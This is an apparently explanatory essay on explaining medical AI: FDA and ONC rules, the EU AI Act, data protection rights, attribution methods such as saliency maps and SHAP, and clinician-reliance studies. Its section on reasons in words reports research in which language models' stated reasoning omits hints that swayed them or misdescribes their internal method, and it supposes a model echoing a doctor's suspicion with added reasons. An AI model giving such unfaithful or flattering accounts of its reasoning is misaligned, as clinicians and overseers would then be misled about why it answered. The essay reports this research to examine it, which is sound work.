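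The time available for a decision also matters. The 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions under the criterion on recommendations. The 2026 version moves this exclusion to the review criterion, on the ground that a professional who must act quickly may be unable to review the basis independently. Cooley gives a response within 24 hours as an example. This fits Schliesser's definition of opacity, which depends on how much time there is. A doctor might be able to check a recommendation in a clinic but not the same one in an emergency.

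The FDA's discussion of the review criterion now also covers automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to an automated output. Cooley complains that the agency still supports this concern with a single article from 2004, published by an institute of aeronautics. That is thin evidence for a rule about doctors, though the concern may still be valid.

The best-known change in the 2026 guidance concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA took the plural "recommendations" in the statute to mean that exempt software had to offer a list of options, which caused trouble for developers when only one option made medical sense. The FDA now says it will exercise enforcement discretion in such cases if the software meets the other criteria. For instance, software may suggest one specific approved drug based on a patient's symptoms and history.

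Cooley says this allows single-recommendation software to count as exempt. Covington says, more carefully, that the FDA has changed only its willingness to enforce the statute, not its reading of it. The agency could presumably reverse the policy without a change in the law, and it has not defined when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". Doctors probably lose little explanation under the new policy. A list gives them alternatives to compare, but they can't learn why the software preferred a good option from seeing two poor ones beside it.

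### A label for predictive tools

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), another part of the American government, sets the conditions for certifying software that holds patients' records. Hospitals need certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes. Certified products support care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

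Citing sources was an early condition. ASTP/ONC (2025), the proposal for the latest reform, recalls that in 2012 the agency began to require decision-support software to display a source or bibliographic citation. That suits a reminder drawn from a published guideline better than a score from a trained model. A rule called HTI-1 therefore introduced 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, and certified software has had to make them available since January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises what they cover:

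- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

People often compare this list, also called a model card, to a nutrition label. It doesn't explain individual scores, so a doctor could read all 31 entries for a pneumonia model and still not know why it gave a patient 0.71. The list could, however, show that the developer had tested the model only on adults, which might matter more if the patient were a child.

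ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the rule required developers to provide the attributes for any predictive tool they supplied as part of their certified product, even if another company had built the tool. A hospital that bought a similar tool separately was not guaranteed this information.

### Why the agency removed the label

ONC's new HTI-5 rule abolishes the requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it removes the source attributes, the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, and the duty to keep both up to date. The text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), sets the general effective date at 60 days after publication and delays three of its amendments until 1 January 2027. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department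 of Health and Human Services*, gives the publication date as 28 October 2026 and the effective date as 28 December 2026, until which the labels remain compulsory.

ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). In one of the revisions, ONC ends the label, as it had proposed.

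The California Department of Justice (2026) set out ONC's reasons in a formal objection to the proposal. ONC argued that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use the attributes, and that the expected savings and benefits had not appeared. It added that oversight was inconsistent because other healthcare technology companies did not have to meet the requirement, and that dropping it would encourage innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of the final rule, ONC also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for all of HTI-5, not just the label.

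Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on the label opposed removing it, and that some argued ONC had the wrong readers in mind. Doctors seldom open a model card during a night shift, but the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams need one before a tool goes live. They can also use it later to compare what the seller promised with what the tool did. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make record software, was broadly pleased with HTI-5, though its statement doesn't mention the label.

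ONC had partly anticipated the objection about readers. In its proposal, as California quotes it, ONC found "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. But the requirement was less than a year old when ONC published the proposal, and hospitals have little reason to publish records of who accessed source attributes.

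California offers evidence to the contrary. In 2022, the state began an inquiry into how hospitals deal with bias in the decision tools they buy. Many hospitals said that important information was proprietary and that they relied on the seller's own assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. California also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. But the respondents were the coalition's own members, and their ratings don't show that they would use a label. California's more persuasive point is that if labels are hard to read, the agency could improve them.

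One of California's examples shows the kind of problem a label might reveal. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported that a widely used algorithm for selecting patients for extra care underestimated how ill Black patients were. It used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, and Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care. A faithful explanation of one patient's low score might have cited few hospital visits and little spending, which would have seemed reasonable. A label stating that the tool predicted costs could have alerted a purchasing team to the problem before the tool scored anyone.

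Leaving safety to the FDA misses many tools inside medical record software, because they fall outside the agency's device review. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the only federal protection left for these tools is the nondiscrimination rule. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use factors such as race, sex or age. Hospitals will now have to get this information from sellers by contract.

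Hospitals can also collect their own evidence. Nonalgorithmic describes records from Medicare's trial of using AI to decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians' review. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or about 58%. The AI was not necessarily wrong in those cases, since a cautious system might pass every doubtful case to a person. But the figure gives a hospital something specific to investigate, and calculating it didn't require an explanation of any of the AI's outputs.

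### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and the data used to develop it. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

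Article 13 is easier to satisfy if "interpret" means knowing what an output indicates about the patient. In the earlier example, a doctor who knew that a raw score of 0.71 corresponded to a 2.4% chance of pneumonia could interpret the score correctly without knowing why it was high. If "interpret" means understanding why the system produced the score, Article 13 comes much closer to the Explanation View. The phrase "where applicable" favours the first reading, since it suggests that some lawful systems will have no explanation.

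Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. These requirements apply as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. The article mentions the interpretation tools "available" but again does not require developers to supply one. Even with full authority to override an output, a doctor may have no good way of telling when to do so.

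Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the system, affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, and, in their view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Medical devices become high-risk by a different route, so Article 86 covers a device only if it also has a listed use, such as emergency patient triage or deciding whether someone is eligible for public healthcare services.

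So Mary would have no right under Article 86 to learn why a network ranked surgery first. A patient whom a triage system put at the back of the queue might well have a right to an explanation, but the hospital would only have to explain the decision and the system's part in it, not how the network calculated the score.

The high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but an amendment has postponed this to 2 August 2028. They may never apply directly, because the European Commission proposed a reform of device law in December 2025, still pending, that would move medical devices to a section of the AI Act where Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly. The Commission would instead have to take those requirements into account when making further rules under device law. Existing device law requires clinical evidence of safety and performance, but not an explanation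 of each output.

### A right to reasons for automated decisions

European data protection law goes further in one respect, because it gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing only about ten euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as inadequate.

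The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

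A printout of CheXNet's arithmetic would therefore not satisfy the Court. The word "actually" in effect also requires some faithfulness, because a plausible explanation written afterwards would not meet the standard if it misdescribed how the system used the person's data. The Court suggested it might be enough to say how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. The explanation of Yaojun's fatigue prediction has this form, and Huang and Grote's worry about organisations choosing harmless examples applies here too.

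The ruling concerned credit, but the right is general. Its main limit in medicine is that it covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and a doctor usually makes the decision. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. A patient might use this reasoning to demand an explanation of the model from a hospital whose doctors simply follow its score, though the claim weakens as the doctors exercise more independent judgment.

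### Britain

In 2024 Britain's medicines and devices regulator joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, developers should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached a result. The principles are not binding, and the words "when available" allow for devices that have no such explanation. The regulator also set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, whose recommendations of September 2026 are also advisory.

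### Sorting the rules

| Rule | Reasons for one output | Evidence about the whole system | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review criterion | Yes, to the doctor, as the "basis" | Recommended in guidance | Software seeking exemption from device regulation |
| FDA device regulation | No | Usually, to the FDA | Software that fails any of the four criteria |
| HTI-1 source attributes | No | Yes, to users | Certified record software, until 28 December 2026 |
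| Certification under HTI-5 | No | No | The same software afterwards |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Help with interpreting it | Yes, to the hospital | Medical devices, from 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Main elements of the decision, to the patient | No | Listed uses, such as emergency triage |
| Data protection law after C-203/22 | Yes, to the person affected | No | Solely automated decisions with significant effects |

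None of these rules requires, as a general condition of use, that a validated system explain every output. The clearest rights to reasons belong to patients and concern decisions, which fits the argument that patients need to be able to contest what happens to them. For doctors to rely on a system, the law mostly requires only evidence about the system, which is consistent with the Validation View.

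The gap HTI-5 leaves is hard to defend on either view. California's letter describes a model that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that a clinic could double-book their slots. It double-booked marginalised patients more often than others. A tool like this does not diagnose or treat anyone, so the FDA is unlikely to regulate it as a device. If it comes with certified record software, the certification rules will not require its developer to give a hospital either reasons for its outputs or evidence of how well it works.

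## What explanation methods show about a model

Developers can use several post hoc methods to give a regulator, a doctor or a patient like Mary reasons for an opaque model's output. These methods extract different facts about the model, and their results are easy to overinterpret. Demand for them has continued even as models have improved. Qi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, still list opacity among the main obstacles to using AI in cancer clinics.

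### Heat maps

Many heat maps start from the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Take again the unit with inputs 0.8 and 0.2, weights of 2 and −1, and an output of 0.71. The slope of the sigmoid at that point is 0.71 × 0.29, or about 0.21, which gives these gradients:

first input: 0.21 × 2 ≈ 0.41

second input: 0.21 × (−1) ≈ −0.21

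So raising the first input by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.004. For an X-ray, software computes such a number for every pixel and colours the pixels with the largest numbers. The result is a saliency map. *Saliency-Bench*, a set of tests for these methods, defines a saliency map as a grid the size of the image that represents each pixel's contribution to the output.

Gradients can miss the feature that produced a high score. If haze in the lung had pushed the unit's sum up to 6, the output would be 0.998 and the gradient for haze only 0.005, because the score would have almost no room left to rise. The map would be nearly blank at the spot that produced the score. Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, such as a black image, moving in small steps to the real image, and adding up the gradients along the way. With a baseline of two zeros, the unit's score rises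 from 0.38 to its actual value of 0.71. The method assigns +0.38 to the first input and −0.05 to the second, which add up to the rise of 0.33.

Grad-CAM, probably the best-known method in medical imaging, traces the score back only to the network's last image layer, not to the pixels. In DenseNet-121, this layer reduces the X-ray to a 7-by-7 grid. Software weights the signals in each cell by how strongly the score depends on them, adds them up, and stretches the grid over the X-ray. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the map shows soft blobs and can't outline a small nodule. Another method, occlusion, needs no gradients. It covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.

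### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players. SHAP, the most popular software for applying them to models, divides a prediction among the factors that went into it. Suppose a model predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia from two facts about the patient:

| Patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither old nor asthmatic | 10% |
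| Old | 20% |
| Asthmatic | 6% |
| Old and asthmatic | 10% |

To explain the 10% for an old patient with asthma, one starts from a patient with neither factor and adds the factors one at a time. The order matters, so the method tries every order and takes the average:

age first: age +10, then asthma −10

asthma first: asthma −4, then age +4

average: age (10 + 4) / 2 = +7, asthma (−10 − 4) / 2 = −7

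The two contributions must cancel out because the patient's risk equals the baseline. A doctor who saw only the score would see nothing unusual about this patient, but the attribution shows two large effects in opposite directions.

The attribution also depends on the baseline. If the baseline were an old patient without asthma, age would contribute nothing and asthma −10, for the same patient and the same model. Both attributions are correct, but a doctor has to know which baseline the software used. SHAP typically uses an average over the training patients.

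Ten factors can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the SHAP software has to approximate for larger models. For images, it treats a group of pixels as one factor. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* used SHAP this way to see which region of an X-ray a network relied on to recognise the body part.

A related method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model to the results. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) imagines LIME's output for a patient at high risk of kidney failure: 25% advanced age, 20% high blood pressure, 15% high creatinine, and so on.

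### The model that learned asthma was good for you

The risks in the table are invented, but the pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma was real. In the mid-1990s, an American project on cost-effective healthcare trained models to estimate pneumonia patients' risk of death. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the plan was to treat low-risk patients at home. Verma and Gill (2021) report an AUC of 0.86 for a neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

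The team nevertheless rejected the network. A separate rule-based model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and a network trained on such data had probably learned the same thing. In logistic regression, someone could find the weight for asthma and change it. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, credits the discovery to people being able to read the rules. He adds that even if the asthma problem had been removed from the network, the team would not have known what other bad patterns remained.

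Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* with a generalized additive model, which gives each factor its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves to get a risk. A doctor can therefore inspect the curve for age or the step for asthma directly. The model is more flexible than logistic regression, and it too learned that asthma lowers the risk. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) reports that it learned the same about a history of heart disease, a history of chest pain and an obstructed airway.

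Doctors could see from the model that it lowered the estimated risk of death for patients with asthma. This was an accurate description of the model, and the pattern in the data was real, since these patients did die less often. But the model could not show why they died less often. An attribution of −7 would look the same whether asthma protected the lungs, hospitals rushed asthmatic patients into intensive care, or people with asthma sought help sooner. Doctors used their knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma to choose between these explanations.

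People needed the same knowledge to tell when the pattern mattered. Caruana calls the original model correct for an insurer's forecasts, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Inspecting the curves would not reveal which use a hospital had in mind. The method also depends on someone finding a pattern odd, so doctors would probably not question a curve that was wrong in a way they expected.

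### Counterfactuals and concepts

A counterfactual explanation, like the one that cited Yaojun's vegan diet, describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Software reruns the model with altered factors to find the smallest change that has the desired effect. If the hospital admits patients whose predicted risk is above 15%, the old patient with asthma stays at home, and the explanation is that the model would have put him above the threshold if he had not had asthma. A doctor would recognize that as absurd faster than they would a −7.

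The statement is also certain to be true of the model, because the software ran the model to check it, but it is very incomplete. With images, the smallest change that alters a score may also be a faint speckle that no radiologist could see. Developers can instead train a second network to generate realistic X-rays and search among those. But if the generated X-ray has both a smaller heart and clearer lungs, the viewer can't tell which of the two changed the score.

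Concept-based methods test a model for concepts that doctors already use. In one, TCAV, a developer collects X-rays that show a concept, such as fluid around the lung, and others that don't. The developer records the outputs of an inner layer of the network for each X-ray, and a simple classifier finds the direction in which the outputs of the two groups differ. The developer then calculates whether shifting the outputs slightly in that direction would raise the pneumonia score of each X-ray in a test set. If it would for 90 out of 100, the score is sensitive to something associated with fluid.

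The direction might represent the portable X-ray machine rather than the fluid if most of the fluid examples came from patients too ill to leave their beds, who are imaged with portable machines. The method can also find only concepts for which someone has collected examples.

### Scrambling the network

An explanation of a network should change if the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test heat maps in two ways. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels.

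Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave practically the same map even after the team had randomised every layer. In the Integrated Gradients maps, the positive and negative values no longer matched the original, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. An edge detector, which traces outlines without any trained model, produced pictures much like some of the maps.

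Adebayo and colleagues argue that if an explanation stays the same when diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random, it does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. A radiologist could not detect this failure from a crisp outline of the lungs, because the outline looks sensible either way.

Neither passing nor failing these tests is conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. In images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A method may fail on a photograph of a single bird because the image contains little else to highlight. Passing proves only that a map depends on the weights, and a program that used the weights as the seed for random speckle would also pass. The check remains in use as a minimum standard, for instance in *Disentangling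 Visual Transformers* (2025), where the maps of a newer type of image network changed greatly after randomisation.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested whether heat maps mark the places where radiologists see disease. They compared seven methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the standard, and a separate group drew their own outlines to show how closely experts agree.

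One measure was overlap, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. Two outlines of 100 squares each that share 50 squares score 50/150, or 0.33. The other was the hit rate, how often the hottest point of the map falls inside the radiologists' outline. Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 did best overall, but its overlap was on average about a quarter lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' on two of the ten findings, but 76% lower on lung lesions, where it did worst. It had more trouble with findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places.

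The network detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the map lay on the device in only 36% of cases. The network may have detected devices from something else in the image, in which case the map correctly revealed a shortcut. Or it may have used the device itself, in which case the map was wrong. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish between these possibilities. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, quotes the team's conclusion that the maps are "not yet reliable enough" to validate individual clinical decisions. This holds in both cases, because a doctor can't tell which one applies either.

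A more direct test of faithfulness is to reveal an X-ray bit by bit, starting with the pixels that a map ranks highest, and measure how quickly the network's score recovers. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports results of this test on chest X-rays: Guided Integrated Gradients scored 0.735, a mask that revealed pixels at random scored 0.683, and Grad-CAM scored 0.594. Grad-CAM therefore did worse than chance, although it had agreed best with radiologists in a different study. Its maps had looked more focused to the researchers, who advise caution about the metric. Their caution is reasonable, because a half-revealed X-ray is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may mean little.

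According to *Saliency-Bench*, a good method should highlight the regions that influence the prediction and align the model's rationale with human reasoning. These aims conflict whenever a model relies on a shortcut. A faithful map would mark the shortcut and so score badly against a radiologist's outline. Developers who choose the method with the best-looking maps may therefore choose the one most likely to hide a fault.

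### What an attribution leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on SHAP and Integrated Gradients that better software won't remove. Both methods are *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. Both are also *linear*: if a model just adds up separate effects, each factor gets the attribution it would have had alone. People often use such attributions to infer how the model would respond if a factor changed a little. The theorem states that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no way of drawing this inference from a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing:

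specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would get 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

Suppose a model with one factor predicts a risk of 10% at a body temperature of 37 degrees, the baseline, and 30% at the patient's 39 degrees. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the two predictions, which is +20 percentage points. But the predicted risk might still be rising at 39 degrees, or it might have peaked at 38.5 and be falling. The attribution is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether a slightly higher temperature would raise or lower the prediction.

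A second model could predict a risk of 10% for a patient with neither old age nor asthma, 17% with old age alone, 3% with asthma alone and 10% with both. The explanation would again be +7 for age and −7 for asthma, but asthma lowers an old patient's predicted risk by 7 points in this model and by 10 in the original.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising a factor would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the factor at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. However, the image tests treated every pixel as a separate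 factor, while doctors want to know about regions, so the results don't show that a highlighted area over the left lung is worthless.

The theorem doesn't make attributions false. The +20 is a correct comparison with the baseline, but reading it as a forecast of what a change would do is a mistake. To find out what a change would do, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the factor and running the model again, many times if necessary. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would show whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray, with no false alarms and more than 90% sensitivity, provided the model's output can't jump too abruptly. A computer can do that many runs quickly. For the pneumonia model, four runs fill in the whole table, which contains more information than the two Shapley values.

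### Where to look and what to see

Even when a heat map correctly marks the region that determined the score, a doctor still doesn't know what the network found there. A bright patch over the lower lung could reflect haze, the edge of the heart, a rib, or the texture that one brand of scanner produces. Grote writes that saliency maps show doctors "where to look but not what to see". Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called this the interpretability gap in 2021, because people have to decide what the explanation means.

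*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows saliency maps that explain why a network might give a photograph of a Siberian husky two different labels. The map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "flute", and both highlight the dog's face. Demonstrations usually include only the map for the correct label, which looks convincing on its own but less so beside the map for a wrong one.

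One reply is that good scientific explanations also leave things out and even include falsehoods. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by pretending that its molecules have no size. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) summarises work by Emily Sullivan, Catherine Elgin, Angela Potochnik and others, who argue that accuracy alone can't measure the value of such idealisations. By the same reasoning, a heat map that leaves out most of a network might still help someone understand the network.

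This only partly answers the complaint that post hoc explanations are inaccurate. Physicists know what the ideal gas model leaves out and at what pressures the omission starts to matter. Users of heat maps seldom know either, and a Guided Backpropagation map could leave out everything the network had learned. A simplified explanation needs evidence that it is good enough for a particular purpose. A coarse map could, for example, work well for finding out whether a network relies on text printed in the corner of the X-ray. Oh and Jin add that conclusions about the disease need further evidence, however faithful the explanation is.

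### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin thinks that people should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use models that need no separate explanation. Her main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A post hoc explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere, since otherwise it could replace the model.
2. People who rely on the explanation can't tell where it goes wrong.
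3. High-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations with unknown errors if there is a good alternative.
4. An interpretable model of similar accuracy is usually available.
5. So high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models.

Premise 1 holds for explanations that imitate the whole model. If a simple imitation agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it misdescribes the model's predictions for the other 10%. An imitation can also agree on every patient for the wrong reasons. If nearly all patients with asthma were prescribed inhalers, an imitation that used inhaler prescriptions would reproduce the pneumonia model's predictions, although the model never used prescriptions. Rudin argues that journalists made this kind of mistake about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They approximated it with a model that included race and concluded that COMPAS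 depended on race.

But an explanation can be partial without being wrong. The counterfactual about asthma is exactly true of the model, even though it could never replace the model. So Rudin's claim that "Explanations must be wrong" is too strong, which leaves her complaint that true explanations often contain too little detail to be useful.

Her support for premise 4 comes mainly from structured data, meaning tables of facts such as age and blood pressure. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than the choice of method did. She also points out that COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs and does no better than three short rules about age and past crimes. If typists got 1% of those inputs wrong, about 73% of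 the forms would contain at least one mistake.

*The Allure of Simplicity* defends a qualified version of her view. Grote distinguishes strong interpretability, as in a short decision tree, from moderate interpretability, which combines deep learning with parts that people can follow. He thinks strongly interpretable models are unlikely to match the best networks on images, and he finds moderate interpretability more promising. His main example is a mammography network by Alina Barnett, Rudin and others. It compares each lesion with typical examples whose edges radiologists had marked, and bases its estimate on the resemblance. A doctor can look at the examples and disagree. The network's AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91.

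Grote notes that nobody knows how an unconstrained network would have done on the same task, so the effect of this interpretability on performance is unknown. He also doubts that there is a sharp distinction between a map built into a network and one added afterwards. One clear advantage of the built-in comparison is that it is actually used to compute the score. But deep layers still determine what counts as a resemblance, so the doctor can see which example the lesion matched but not why.

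Whether accuracy and interpretability conflict therefore depends on the task. In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, the opaque model's AUC was nine points higher than the interpretable model's, but additive models later closed most of that gap. A hospital that wants to predict risk from a table of clinical facts has good reason to try an interpretable model first. The choice is harder for X-rays. If the opaque network is clearly more accurate, Grote thinks the decision may ultimately depend on values. He would prefer a model whose workings are reasonably clear and stable to one that does very well in some hospitals and fails badly in others. That preference assumes that the interpretable model will be more stable, which only tests in several hospitals could establish.

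### Reasons in words

Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences, but they generate these sentences in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes how the model reached the diagnosis. For example, a model that reads X-rays might write that haze in the lower right lung, together with a fever, suggests pneumonia. This seems to close the interpretability gap because it identifies the finding as well as its location, even if the model reached the diagnosis in some other way.

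In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, presumably because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, it did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now nearly two years old, and the rates for current models may be quite different.

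In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and other researchers at the company traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. They also gave it the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and asked which symptom to check next. Features related to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active before the model answered, and suppressing them changed the answer. Here the model seems to have used the diagnosis a doctor would have had in mind.

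A model's stated reasons don't always reflect how it reached its answer, and they sound equally plausible whether they do or not. In a hospital, the doctor's own remark could act as a hint. Suppose she types that she suspects pneumonia, and the model agrees, citing the haze in the image and the fever. If her remark caused the agreement, the model has repeated her opinion with reasons added, and she may mistake it for a second opinion. She could check by submitting the case again without the remark.

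## Whether explanations help doctors rely on the right outputs

An incomplete or even partly unfaithful explanation might still help a doctor notice that an output is wrong, but it might also make the wrong output more convincing. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians a model's outputs, some of them wrong, with and without explanations.

### Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones

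Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to numerical estimates, which are rarely exactly right. Under this definition, clinicians rely appropriately if they follow the model when its estimate is better than their own and ignore it when it is worse. Following a worse estimate is over-reliance, and ignoring a better one is under-reliance.

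One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, or deferring too readily to a machine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, and the researchers made the first ten correct to build credibility, so the size of the effect may differ in practice. But the experiment is much better evidence about doctors than the 2004 aeronautics article that the FDA cites.

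Many studies measure how confident clinicians are in their own decisions, how much they say they trust the model, or how often they follow it. All of these can rise without clinicians getting better at accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, following it more often always counts as an improvement, even if the explanations would have made people accept any advice, right or wrong.

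Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients and gets 80 right. An explanation makes doctors ten percentage points more likely to accept any output, right or wrong:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 48 of 80 (60%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 30 points | 30 points |
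| Correct final decisions | 62 | 68 |

The doctors are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, yet they make six more correct decisions because they accept more outputs from a model that is usually right. If the model were right about only 20 of the 100 patients, the same change in behaviour would reduce their correct decisions from 68 to 62. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy therefore can't show whether explanations improved the doctors' judgment.

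### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States to read about patients with acute respiratory failure, look at their chest X-rays, and judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant was due to see two cases without a model, three with a standard model's predictions, and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. About half the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

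Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. Explaining the biased model therefore improved accuracy by about two points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. This gives little reason to expect a useful effect but doesn't rule one out, since 7.2 points would be more than half of the 11.3-point loss.

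According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations explicitly showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Explanations are supposed to expose this kind of error, so they had a fair chance to work.

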